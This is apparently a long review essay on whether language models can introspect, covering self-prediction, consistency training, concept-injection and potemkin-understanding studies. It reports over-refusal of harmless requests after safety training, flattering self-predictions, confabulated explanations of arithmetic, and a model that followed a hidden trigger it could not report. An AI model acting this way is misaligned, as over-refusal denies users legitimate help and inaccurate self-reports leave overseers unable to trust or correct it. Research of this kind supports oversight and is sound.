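Learning to reflect doesn't always improve the answers a model gives before reflecting. *Confident First, Reflective Second* (2026) studies models that answer a question about a video, reflect, and then answer again. Let a be the accuracy of the first answers, ρ the share of wrong answers that reflection corrects, and δ the share of right answers that it spoils. The final accuracy is

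(1 − δ)a + ρ(1 − a) = ρ + (1 − ρ − δ)a.

If ρ is 0.4 and δ is 0.1, raising first-answer accuracy from 60 to 70 per cent raises final accuracy only from 70 to 75 per cent. A reward for the final answer therefore reflects only half of any improvement in the first answer, and that share shrinks as the model gets better at correcting mistakes. In the experiments, this kind of reward made reflection more useful but left first-answer accuracy roughly unchanged.

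Counterfactual reflection training avoids this problem because its loss doesn't depend on the outcome of the task, so a good reflection can't make up for bad behaviour. The effect of learning to explain on behaviour may therefore depend on whether training lets a later explanation make up for what the model did.

### Making descriptions and behaviour constrain each other

Li proposes training a model's explanations to match its behaviour, and also training its behaviour to match its explanations. The second would encourage the model to use mechanisms people can describe. Sam Marks, commenting on a draft, objected that training might disrupt the mechanism for introspection instead of changing reports and behaviour together. In response, Li suggests training only weights that play no part in introspection, although researchers would first have to find them.

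Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions containing a hint, then trained a copy to predict how removing the hint would affect the original model's answer. The copy was exactly right 83.4 per cent of the time, compared with 58.1 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B after the same training and 8.9 per cent for Qwen without it. The model being explained stayed frozen, so the experiment couldn't show whether learning to explain changes behaviour. Li and colleagues propose training a model to match its explanations as future work, noting that an explanation can be a good standard to follow even if it is inaccurate.

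Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Position* that progress in each direction should help the other, because well-behaved models are easier to explain and models that can explain themselves are easier to control. They also warn of trivial solutions, such as a model so cautious that it never contradicts itself, and cite work in which consistency training made models more sycophantic.

Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, put the proposal into practice with Llama 3.1 8B. The model states a rule for a category of requests, such as those that encourage discrimination, and separately answers a request from that category. Eight differently instructed copies of the original model judge whether the answer follows the rule. Reinforcement learning then minimises

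L = λL_behaviour + (1 − λ)L_explanation.

With λ = 1, training changes the answers to fit the rules. This reduced the share of harmful HarmBench requests that succeeded from 15.0 to 0.5 per cent, but raised refusals of harmless requests from 1 to 10 per cent. With λ = 0, training changes the rules to fit the answers. As a test of the rules, another model used them to write requests that Llama should refuse. Llama refused 36 per cent of these before training and 92 per cent afterwards.

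Training the rules also reduced HarmBench failures somewhat, even though a penalty discouraged changes to the answers. This is modest evidence that changing reports affects behaviour. The evidence in the other direction is mixed. After training on answers alone, Llama refused 62 per cent of the requests that its rules implied it should refuse, but its rules became worse guides to its behaviour on borderline requests. The researchers measured this with

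gain = (accuracy with rule − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without),

where accuracy is how often another model correctly predicts whether Llama will refuse. The gain fell from −0.09 to −0.29, so the rules misled the predictor more than before. Training only the rules raised it to 0.81.

The improvement in behaviour may not have depended on the stated rules either. A baseline that rewarded answers the model would endorse, without showing the judge a rule, did slightly better than behaviour training on the refusal test. Pres and colleagues suggest that the model may already have had usable self-knowledge, and that a stated rule can sometimes narrow it too much.

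Neither setting directly tests whether changing reports is enough to change behaviour, because one rewards the behaviour itself and the other discourages changes to it. Training a medical model only to say that it ignores users' suggestions, as in Li's example, would test this directly, provided that nothing else constrained its diagnoses.

Consistency is also a poor measure of whether a rule is useful. Without safeguards, the models often drifted towards claiming that they would "be safe" in every situation, which is hard to contradict but predicts very little. Pres and colleagues warn that their method may discourage effective strategies that are hard to put into words. If so, reports and behaviour could come to agree partly because training had removed behaviour the model couldn't describe.

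## Accurate self-descriptions without access to one's own states

Training can make a model's reports and behaviour agree, but they can also agree only because the model has a general theory of how chatbots behave. To check whether the model's self-descriptions draw on more specific information about itself, researchers often test for privileged access by comparing them with another model's descriptions of it.

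### Predicting oneself better than another model can

The best-known test of this kind is in *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024). Models had to predict properties of the answers they would give to hypothetical prompts, without writing out those answers first. For example, a model had to predict the second character of its answer if it were asked to continue the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji". If it would continue with "Togo", the right prediction is "o".

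The researchers fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, then fine-tuned other models on the same examples. The test questions covered the same properties as the training, such as the second character or whether a number was even, but used new datasets. Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama correctly only 31.8 per cent of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4 per cent on itself, and Llama scored 36.6 per cent on GPT-4o. More data would probably not have closed the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy about Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 examples.

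A second experiment tested whether the predictions follow changes in behaviour. Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that had learned to predict its own behaviour and fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This also changed its answers to prompts outside the training data. On those prompts, its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and its old behaviour 21.7 per cent. A stored description of the old behaviour would have produced the opposite pattern, so the predictions seem to be at least partly grounded.

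Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. For example, a model asked for the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount" might internally produce "Fuji" and then extract the "u".

Simulation would also explain many of the failures. Even after training, the models did no better than always guessing the most common answer at predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of a story's main character, or the length of a response. A model can't compose a whole review internally before producing its first word. Self-prediction also gave no advantage in predicting whether a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would change the model's answer. Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5 per cent accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5 per cent.

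### A skill that stays narrow

Self-prediction didn't generalise far either. Binder and colleagues tested the trained models on the Situational Awareness Dataset, a benchmark of self-knowledge. The models improved on a token-prediction task that resembled their training, but not consistently on anything else. They were also no better at coordinating with copies of themselves.

If the training had given the models general access to information about themselves, it should have helped them answer other questions that depend on that information. Plunkett and colleagues' training on preference reports did carry over to characters whose preferences the models had not been taught, but the models still had to report the same kind of weights. Practice at self-report seems to transfer more easily to new content than to new kinds of question.

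The advantage over other models also depends on the task. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to judge claims about how changes to a prompt would alter their answers. Both improved, including on prompts from a different source. But when one model was trained on the same data about the other, it did just as well, so the improvement is no evidence of privileged access. Li and colleagues, however, had found that Qwen3-8B had a large advantage when predicting the effect of removing a hint. *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks in favourable conditions, but neither universal nor reliable.

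*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) makes a case for introspection that doesn't rely on training models to predict themselves. In its four tasks, a model must predict a particular word of its answer, predict which side of an ethical dilemma it would choose after written reasoning, identify which of five similar questions produced one of its answers, and guess a secret word from clues written by another copy of itself. Across ten models, self-prediction was more accurate than prediction by other models (p = 0.021). But models that did well on one task didn't reliably do well on the others. For example, Llama 3.3 70B was the best at the two prediction tasks but not at the other two.

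This comparison is a weaker control than Binder and colleagues' because the other models had not studied the target's behaviour. A model's guess about what any model would say is likely to resemble its own answer, even if the model has no information specifically about itself.

The internal evidence from the ethical dilemmas has a similar problem. In Qwen3-32B, asking for a prediction made the model spread its attention more widely over the text than asking for an immediate choice did. Copying this attention pattern into the immediate-choice run reproduced 23.9 per cent of the change in the answer. Naphade and colleagues think the wider attention leads to a more careful analysis of the dilemma. If so, this analysis may improve the model's prediction of its considered choice without the model examining its own dispositions.

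### Judging grammar without consulting one's own grammar

Knowledge of grammar was philosophers' standard example of knowledge that people use but can't state. Language models can answer questions about grammar well. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested whether those answers come from the knowledge the models use to produce sentences.

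They used pairs of sentences with a small difference that makes one ungrammatical, as in "The keys are here" and "The keys is here". They measured the preferences of 21 open models in two ways, without fine-tuning. The direct measure was

log P(S₁) − log P(S₂),

where P is the probability that the model gives to a sentence. If the first sentence is eight times as probable as the second, the score is about 2.1. For the other measure, they asked questions such as which sentence was better English, and compared the probabilities of the two possible replies.

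Both methods usually favoured the right sentence, but they agreed only a little more often than they would by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was about 0.25. If each method were right 90 per cent of the time, they would agree on 82 per cent of pairs by chance, and on 86.5 per cent with a kappa of 0.25.

Song and colleagues then compared each model's answers with the sentence probabilities of other models, including some that differed from it only in random seed. The answers matched the model's own probabilities no better than they matched those of the models with different seeds. Song and colleagues conclude that the knowledge behind the answers is real but distinct from the knowledge the model uses to assign probabilities. They also point out that Binder and colleagues compared quite different models, so Llama's advantage over GPT-4o in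 predicting Llama might reflect those differences rather than introspection.

### Descriptions that fit any assistant

Developers mostly want to know about behaviour more important than second characters or grammar. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) used nine evaluations covering behaviours including sycophancy, lying under pressure, demographic bias, cheating on tasks and misbehaviour by agents. For sycophancy, they measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer in each academic subject when the user objected. The model then predicted these rates, and its score was the correlation between the predicted and measured rates. The study covered nine models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, and ran three of them with and without reasoning.

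Each question about the model itself had a counterpart about "capable AI agents in general":

| Information given to the model | Correlation when asked about itself | Correlation when asked about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 |

The models' answers evidently contained some accurate information about how assistants behave, but asking a model about itself gave no added accuracy. The average of other models' answers about themselves had a correlation of 0.35 with the target model's behaviour, and predicted it better than the target's own answers did. Part of this gap probably comes from averaging, which cancels out some of the errors in individual answers.

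The results would mean little if all the models behaved alike, since there would be nothing specific to know. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated how much of the measurable variation in a model's behaviour is its own:

1 − (r / c)²,

where r is the correlation between the model's behaviour and the average behaviour of the others, and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, the share is about 0.56. It was only about 0.04 for an evaluation of academic ability, where models find the same subjects hard, but about 0.97 for evaluations of whether agents break the policies they are supposed to follow. On the two policy evaluations, questions about the model itself did beat questions about agents in general, at 0.11 and 0.22 compared with −0.09 and 0.02. But other models' answers about themselves did about as well or better, at 0.24 and 0.21.

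The one consistent effect of asking models about themselves was to make their answers more flattering. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models given only a description of the situation predicted a rate for themselves that was 0.15 lower than for agents in general, on a scale from 0 to 1. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never give in to a user's objection in any subject.

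Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour. The models got better at predicting their own behaviour on the kind of question in the training data, but the training changed that behaviour, as Li had warned could happen. For example, a model that gave in 30 per cent of the time before training might learn to report that rate but give in only 20 per cent of the time by the end of training, so its report would be out of date.

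Their explanation for the narrow gains is that a model computes the second character of an answer in the same pass that produces the answer, so training can connect that information to a report. A rate across many situations isn't present in any single pass because it depends on how the weights respond to all of those situations, so training can only add a stored statement about it. If this is right, shared structure could let a model report a learned rule or preference without providing information about how often it lies or gives in to pressure.

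### What a missing advantage can rule out

When a model predicts itself no better than others do, it is tempting to conclude that its reports don't come from its own states. Whether this follows depends on how similar the models are. Suppose a model's answers about grammar come entirely from its own sentence probabilities, plus random noise, and correlate with them at 0.3. Their correlation with a second model's probabilities should then be

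0.3 × ρ,

where ρ is the correlation between the two models' probabilities. This gives 0.27 for a near-twin with a ρ of 0.9, and 0.15 for a more distant model with a ρ of 0.5. For the model itself, ρ is 1 and the result is 0.3, exactly what its similarity to itself would predict. A statistical control for similarity would therefore find no special advantage, although the answers were fully grounded. The low agreement between the two measures is better evidence for Song and colleagues' conclusion than the lack of an advantage.

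The same reasoning makes the results in *Strangers to Themselves* look worse for self-knowledge. When the models saw the exact questions, their answers correlated at 0.27 with their own behaviour and 0.25 with other models' behaviour. But the models behaved quite differently from one another, and even the average behaviour of the other models correlated at only 0.53 with the target model's. If the answers had come from each model's own dispositions, they should have correlated with other models' behaviour at roughly 0.14, or 0.19 after a correction for noise. The actual figure was higher, which suggests that the answers came mostly from general knowledge about AI assistants.

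These studies are strong evidence against inferring shared structure from accurate reports, because a model can answer correctly using what it has read about grammar or chatbots. They are much weaker evidence against shared structure itself, because a model can report a rule such as 3x + 2 directly from its own state and still have no advantage over outsiders. Giving a model random preferences, as Plunkett and colleagues did, prevents it from relying on general knowledge, and Atkinson and colleagues' internal measurements then help show where accurate reports come from.

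### Comparing a report with the state it describes

Even when researchers measure the internal state directly, a model can seem aware of its activations while relying on the text. In one design, researchers train a probe to detect whether a described action is unethical, label texts by the probe's reading of a model's activations, and ask the model to predict the labels after seeing some examples. Singh and colleagues repeated this with a probe trained on randomly shuffled labels, so that its direction still existed in the activations but no longer corresponded to anything obvious in the text. The accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell almost to that of always guessing the more common label, so the model had probably succeeded in the original test by recognising unethical actions in the text.

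Models' reports of their sampling temperature also seem to come from the text they have written. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes an experiment in which models wrote a "crazy" sentence and then estimated their temperature. They generally reported a high temperature whatever the setting was, and another model that read the same text estimated the temperature just as well.

A report can also depend on an internal state that the question itself created. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) used probes to track wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight models with between 1 billion and 27 billion parameters, over 100 conversations each. At every turn, they asked the model for a rating from 0 to 9, such as how happy it was. Even where probe readings and ratings were reliably related, the reading before the question explained only 2.0 per cent of the variation in the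 ratings, while the reading just after it explained 13.6 per cent.

The question shifted the reading by about three standard deviations, as did a neutral question about the length of the last response. Steering a model along a probe's direction usually changed its rating as expected, so the ratings had a real internal cause, but that cause was mostly not the model's state during the conversation. The ratings were also unspecific, since the probe for the rated concept was the closest match in only 9 of 32 combinations of model and concept.

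### Planting a thought

A researcher who puts a state into a model knows what a correct report would be. In the main experiment, Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject thoughts into its activations, and asked whether it detected one. Lindsey then added a concept vector to the activations. When the vector represented text in capital letters, Claude Opus 4.1 replied that it noticed an injected thought related to loudness or shouting. It reported the injection before its own words could have revealed the concept. In tests with 50 random words, it noticed and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials at the best injection layer and strength. It never claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection.

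Morris and Plunkett warn in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* that an intervention can still change a model's report directly instead of through the state being reported, which they call causal bypassing. Asking a model to name an injected concept is very open to this objection, because a vector for "bread" makes the model more likely to say "bread" whether or not it has detected the injection. Asking whether an injection occurred seemed safer to them, because that vector has no obvious connection with the idea of having been injected.

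A commenter on their post described another way a model could report an injected concept without access to its own state. Imagine a playwright who will win $1,000 for working the word "aardvark" naturally into a play. In one scene, a surgeon stimulates a patient's brain and asks whether the patient feels anything. The playwright makes the patient say yes and describe an aardvark. Similarly, an injected vector might make a model more likely to talk about bread, and claiming to detect a thought would give it a way to do so. Lindsey tested this by also inviting the model to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing. Claude could then mention bread without claiming to detect anything, but it still reported injections in 18 per cent of 50 trials. This makes the commenter's explanation less likely, although the model might still be more likely to bring up the concept by claiming to detect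 it than by accepting the invitation.

An injection might also make models more likely to say yes to any question. Lindsey found no increase in affirmative answers to unrelated questions, but *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that this bias confounds yes-or-no tests in small models. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, ran more demanding controls on Qwen3-235B, with questions that resembled the original prompt. At one setting, an injection led the model to say in 29 per cent of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3 per cent that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it was as likely to claim that another model had received an injection as that it had received one itself. But at the layers where it rarely made that claim about other models, it reported its own injections more often than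 it gave any of these false answers.

Singh and colleagues argue that the models may be detecting that something is unusual, not that someone has altered their activations. They added trials in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with a concept, but nothing was injected. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which could both pass the original test, often reported injections in these trials. They couldn't tell these trials from real injections even when "manipulation of the text" was one of the options. Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an anomaly can still count as introspection under Lindsey's criteria.

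### Noticing a concept and naming it

A model could detect an injection without having any information about the injected concept. When Qwen detected an injection but named the wrong concept, it guessed "apple" 74.8 per cent of the time. Wrong guesses in general tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things, and were unrelated to the injected concept. When Lederman and Mahowald put the concept word in the model's earlier reply as a hint, correct naming rose by up to 17.7 percentage points, but detection rose by at most 11.4. They conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then identify it by other means.

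*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) examined how Gemma 3 27B detects injected thoughts. The researchers used a tool that breaks the output of the feed-forward layers into many separate features. Some of these features, called gates, promote the answer "No" and are most active when nothing has been injected. An injection activates many other features, called evidence carriers, in earlier layers. These suppress the gates, which weakens the default "No" and allows the model to report that it has detected a thought.

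To test this, the researchers injected concepts while resetting the gates to the values they have without an injection. Detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. They also started some of the model's answers with a claim to have detected a thought, so that the model only had to name the concept. Resetting the gates reduced correct naming much less, from 57.7 to 46.2 per cent. Detection worked best with injections in the middle layers, while naming worked best with injections in late layers. The two abilities seem to rely on largely different mechanisms, with some overlap.

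Detection also depends heavily on the training that follows initial text prediction. Before that training, the model claimed to detect injected thoughts in 42.3 per cent of trials without an injection, about as often as in trials with one. It began to distinguish the two kinds of trial with preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. But training can also suppress reports. When the researchers removed a direction responsible for refusals, detection at a lower injection strength rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, while false alarms rose only from 0 to 7.3 per cent. A model's denial that it noticed anything is therefore poor evidence that the information is unavailable to it.

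Detection might matter less if it worked only for artificial disturbances. Tang and colleagues found that in models they had trained to report neuron activations, the components that detected anomalies also helped to report naturally occurring values. However, Lindsey found that the best layer for detecting injected thoughts in Opus 4.1, about two-thirds of the way through the model, had no effect on whether the model accepted an inserted word as intentional. A layer just past the middle had the largest effect. Models may therefore have several separate mechanisms for reporting on themselves.

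None of these experiments directly tests whether the mechanism that detects a concept is separate from the mechanisms that reason with it. Researchers could inject "spider", reset the gates, and ask the model, "How many legs does the animal you're thinking of have?" If the model answered eight but denied detecting a thought, it could use the concept without being able to notice the injection. This result seems likely, because resetting the gates had little effect on naming.

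A separate detector would not undermine the argument that reporting and wide use share a basis, because that argument is about the content of a state, such as "spider", and not about detecting that the state is unusual. Experiments that plant J-space vectors test the content more directly, since the model only has to name the concept. But a separate detector would matter to developers who hope that models will volunteer information about themselves. A model might be able to name a concept influencing its behaviour when asked the right question, but never detect that influence without being asked.

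## Explaining without applying, and applying without explaining

A model can have one ability but lack a closely related one. For example, it may name a planted concept without noticing that anything was planted. Similarly, models sometimes explain a rule correctly and then break it, or get the right answer but misdescribe their method. Separate representations for explaining and applying a rule would account for both failures, but so would a single representation that the model uses unreliably, much as a chess player who knows the rules can still overlook a check.

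### Defining a rhyme scheme and then breaking it

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o to explain an ABAB rhyme scheme. It correctly answered that the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. But when it had to complete a poem in that scheme, it ended the third line with "soft", although the first line ended in "out". It then correctly answered that these words don't rhyme.

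Their name for this comes from Potemkin villages, elaborate facades with nothing behind them, and their definition starts from the way exams work for people. An interpretation of a concept is a function f that labels every relevant text, such as a possible definition or example, as valid (1) or invalid (0). Let f\* be the correct interpretation and F the set of interpretations that people actually hold. A keystone is a minimal set S of test items such that

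if f is in F and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*.

Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables instead of seven will define haikus incorrectly and make the same mistake when writing them. If every human misunderstanding shows up in the definition, asking for a definition is enough to test whether a person understands the concept. A model has potemkin understanding if it passes such a test, called a keystone, but still interprets the concept incorrectly.

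To measure how common this is, the researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models got 94.2 per cent of the definitions right. Each model then had to apply the concepts it had defined correctly by classifying examples, producing examples that met certain constraints, and editing examples so that they did or didn't fit the concept. The potemkin rate, the share of these tasks that a model got wrong, was 0.55 for classification and 0.40 for both producing and editing.

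*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises the researchers for doubling the error rates they reported. They doubled the classification rate so that guessing would score 1, so the reported 55 per cent means that the models misclassified about 27 per cent of examples. The post also halves the other two rates, which seems to be a mistake because the doubling applied only to tasks where guessing succeeds half the time.

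Its other objections are harder to answer. The study had no human baseline, and students often memorise definitions they can't use, so a definition may not be a keystone even for people. The examples of psychological bias came from 40 posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Experts labelled the posts, but it can be debatable whether a post shows a particular bias, so some of the models' errors may be reasonable disagreements. However, Mancoridis and colleagues also tried a stricter keystone that required several correct classifications as well as a correct definition. Models that passed it did only modestly better on further examples, so relying on a definition alone doesn't explain most of the failures.

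A second test reveals more about what goes on inside the models. Each model produced an example or a non-example of a concept, then judged its own text in a separate conversation. GPT-4o disagreed with itself 32 per cent of the time, so it can't have been applying one mistaken interpretation consistently. It might have had two conflicting representations, or one that had too little influence on what it wrote. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that works through a problem in writing before it answers, disagreed with itself only 2 per cent of the time but still misclassified about 24 per cent of the researchers' examples. Internal conflict is therefore a poor explanation for its errors. It may have misunderstood some concepts consistently, disagreed with the labels, or found its own examples easier to judge.

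Definitions of famous concepts are also a special kind of explanation. A model has read the definition of a haiku many times and can recite it without using whatever it uses to write haiku. GPT-3.5, by contrast, had seen only the inputs and outputs of functions such as 3x + 2 when it defined them. The argument for a shared basis is mainly that a model which uses a concept widely will be able to report it, which is compatible with reports having other sources. Potemkins count against the reverse inference, that a model which explains a concept well will apply it well.

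### Separate regions for explaining and doing

Zhang (2025), in *Comprehension Without Competence*, makes the stronger claim that explanation and execution use geometrically separate pathways. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.9 and gave 9.11 − 9.9 as 0.21 instead of −0.79. Yet it correctly explained how to compare decimals, using the same two numbers as an example and concluding that 9.90 is larger.

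Zhang calls this "computational split-brain syndrome" and attributes it to three features of current models. Their representations of numbers mix in associations from other contexts, such as software versions, where 9.11 does come after 9.9. Their feed-forward layers can only approximate exact operations. And training on next-token prediction gives them no mechanism for using a description of a procedure to help them carry it out.

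The geometric evidence comes from t-SNE, a method that flattens vectors with thousands of dimensions into a two-dimensional map. It is designed to keep close neighbours together, but the larger distances on the map are unreliable, and Zhang acknowledges that it may miss relevant structure. Even activations that are far apart in the original space could share the part that carries the rule. Suppose a model's activation is (5, 0, 1) when it explains how to compare decimals and (0, 5, 1) when it compares them, and only the last number carries the rule. The cosine similarity is 1/26, or about 0.04, so the two activations would look almost unrelated even though the part that carries the rule is identical.

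A request for an explanation also differs from a request for a calculation in its wording, format and expected length, any of which could separate the activations. A useful control would be a task that the model both explains and performs reliably, such as adding single digits. If the activations for explaining and performing that task are just as far apart, the distance can't be causing the failures.

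The worked example also counts against a strict split, because the model made the comparison correctly while explaining. It evidently had a working procedure but failed to use it when asked the question directly.

Goodfire's *A geometric calculator* describes a mechanism that fits badly with the picture of isolated patterns. To find the month six months after August, Llama 3.1 8B converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts the result to February. It does this with its ordinary machinery for addition, although a separate circular representation of the 12 months might seem more natural. Zhang anticipates findings like this and suggests that such circuits may be coordinated pattern matching rather than true computation. Even so, the model uses the same machinery for ordinary sums and for months, which isolated patterns would not allow.

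### Newer models and the effect of a reminder

The models in these two studies date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and their mistakes are a poor guide to those of current models. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), six models counted letters in words, a task that models could for a long time explain better than they could perform. Overall accuracy was 80.3 per cent without reasoning and 99.3 per cent with high reasoning, and the two Claude models made no mistakes in either condition. *What Makes a Gavagai?* (2026) tested 16 models that process both images and text. In the text version of the task, the models had little trouble following a simple rule once they were told it, and all but one scored at least 0.98. When they had to infer the rule, ten scored only 0.46 to 0.69.

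Larger gaps remain when a model has to work out for itself that a piece of knowledge is relevant. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) uses two-sentence stories to test this. In one, Mary picks up a closed can of crisps in a supermarket and walks to the till, not knowing that the crisps are mouldy. Models had to say whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay for the crisps or report the mould, and whether paying was reasonable. In a later version of the study, GPT-5 was right 98.5 per cent of the time about what the character knew, 64.4 per cent about what the character would do, and 40.0 per cent about whether the action was reasonable. Guessing would get 50 per cent on that last question, so the model was often blaming people for ignoring facts they couldn't have known.

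Models did much better when reminded of their own answer to the question about Mary's knowledge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 67.0 to 96.9 per cent on behaviour and from 24.9 to 84.1 per cent on reasonableness. The reminder only repeated what the model had already answered, so the model apparently had the necessary knowledge and failed to use it. Telling models to think step by step helped less. In one story, a neighbour sees a woman carrying a toolbox in which she has hidden a venomous snake. GPT-4o reasoned at length about the snake's danger and concluded that the neighbour would call animal control, without considering that the neighbour couldn't see the snake.

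However, a reminder does more than strengthen a representation that is already active. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, found that a reminder raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on questions about behaviour from 28.9 to 63.2 per cent. They warn that such a recovery doesn't prove that the model had already encoded everything it needed. The model may represent that Mary doesn't know only when someone asks about it. In that case there is neither a second representation nor a misused one, because the relevant representation wasn't active when the model predicted what Mary would do. Researchers could check this by looking for that representation in the model's activations while it answers the question about behaviour.

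Another of their results suggests that the different uses of this knowledge don't all improve together. When they showed Llama an answered example from the same type of scenario, its accuracy on questions about behaviour rose to 66.0 per cent, but its accuracy on questions about reasonableness fell from 26.2 to 14.0 per cent. If the example had simply made the model rely more on what Mary knows, both accuracies should have risen.

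Reasoning narrows the gap in some practical tasks. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) tested whether models could tell that a task needed an external tool and whether they then used one. The researchers took the share of cases where a model judged correctly but acted wrongly and subtracted the share where it acted correctly but judged wrongly. For tasks that always required a tool, the difference was 42.58 percentage points in the standard version of a large Qwen3 model and 1.96 in its reasoning version. Because the gap shrinks this much, it is unlikely to be a fixed feature of the architecture.

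### Adding 36 and 59

The best-documented case of applying without explaining involves a sum. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. It uses two routes at once:

- One route estimates the size of the answer. Features for numbers of roughly the right size combine in a kind of lookup table for "about 36 plus about 60", which activates a feature for a sum near 92.
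- The other route finds only the last digit. A feature for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 activates a feature for a sum ending in 5.

The candidates ending in 5 include 85, 95 and 105. The closest to 92 is 95, which is the answer.

When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: 6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1, then 3 + 5 + 1 = 9. They traced the sum again in this longer conversation and found the same two routes. The model's account was a confabulation, though the method it described is valid.

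The two methods would also go wrong in different ways. A pupil who forgets to carry the 1 gets 85. The model's method has no carrying step, but it would also give 85 if its estimate were 89 instead of 92, because 85 is the nearest number to 89 that ends in 5. Anyone who used the model's explanation to predict which sums the model is likely to get wrong would look for sums with carries, when they should look for sums it estimates poorly.

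Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the mismatch comes from training. The model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but it had to learn to do arithmetic "in its head" without such examples. Other models don't follow the school method either. Kantamneni and Tegmark's *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* finds that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix and proposes that they add by manipulating it.

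### Reporting content and reporting process

A model can report what one of its states represents, such as the sum 95 (content), or how it got from one state to another (process). In the addition case, the model fails to report process. The argument for a shared basis mainly concerns content, because other parts of the model need the sum and not the method.

The rule 3x + 2 is content in this sense, although it sounds like a procedure. It describes how outputs depend on inputs, and it is correct whether the model computes 3x by multiplying x by three, adding x to itself twice, or subtracting x from 4x. Similarly, the weights that Plunkett and colleagues' models reported describe how much noise or price matters to a choice, not the steps that lead to it. A model can therefore describe its rule or preferences accurately without being able to describe how it applies them.

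People have the same limit. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) points out that someone who explains a remark gives reasons for it and doesn't describe their neural activity. But the comparison is only partial, because the model's mistake was to give the wrong sequence of steps, at the same level of description as the two routes, rather than to leave out its activations.

The addition circuitry poses a deeper problem for the argument, because the model uses it in many contexts but can't report it. The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was also active in tables of astronomical measurements, a spreadsheet of costs and academic references. In one reference, to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model had to predict the year of publication. The journal was founded in 1960, so the answer was 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature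 with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

A defender could answer that a circuit can be widely used without its method being widely readable. Many tasks use the sum from the addition circuit without needing any information about how it was calculated. This seems right, but it narrows what counts as wide use, much as Gareth Evans's treatment of grammar did. A real counterexample would be a model that could use information about its method for other purposes, such as predicting which sums it would get wrong, but couldn't describe the method.

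Training might also enable models to report on their internal processes. Li and colleagues hypothesise that a model can learn to describe its own internal mechanisms better than other models can describe them. Singh and colleagues object that this advantage would follow from the architecture, because a model explaining itself works in its own representational space, while another model must first translate those representations into its own. The advantage would then be weak evidence of a special capacity for introspection, but the reports could still be accurate and useful.

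Some models also fail to report content. The model that followed a hidden trigger couldn't report it, and the partly trained Qwen model chose well between washing machines but misreported its preferences. Agarwal's model avoided garlic and butter but rarely listed them when asked what it avoided. A probe on its activations beat base rates at predicting what it would avoid by only 6.4 percentage points, and for only two of the five ingredients. The model's own predictions about individual ingredients were more accurate than the probe's, so it had trouble listing its constraints but hadn't generally lost access to them.

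The gap between using grammar and judging it can also depend on model size. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) compared how often Gemma 3 models gave grammatical sentences higher probability than ungrammatical ones with how often they picked out the grammatical sentences when asked. In the languages with the most training data, the gap fell from 22.8 percentage points in the smallest model to 3.8 in the largest. The smaller gap doesn't show that larger models answer using the knowledge behind their probabilities, because two separate stores of knowledge can both be accurate.

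### Several mechanisms behind one answer

*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) gives a general account of why a model can have one of these abilities without the other. Many mechanisms of uneven quality contribute to each output, and they can reinforce, replace or override one another. Queloz and Beckmann call this polyphony and compare it to a jury whose members change every day. Each new panel reads the notes left on a table and adds its own, nobody presides, and the jury must finally give a single verdict.

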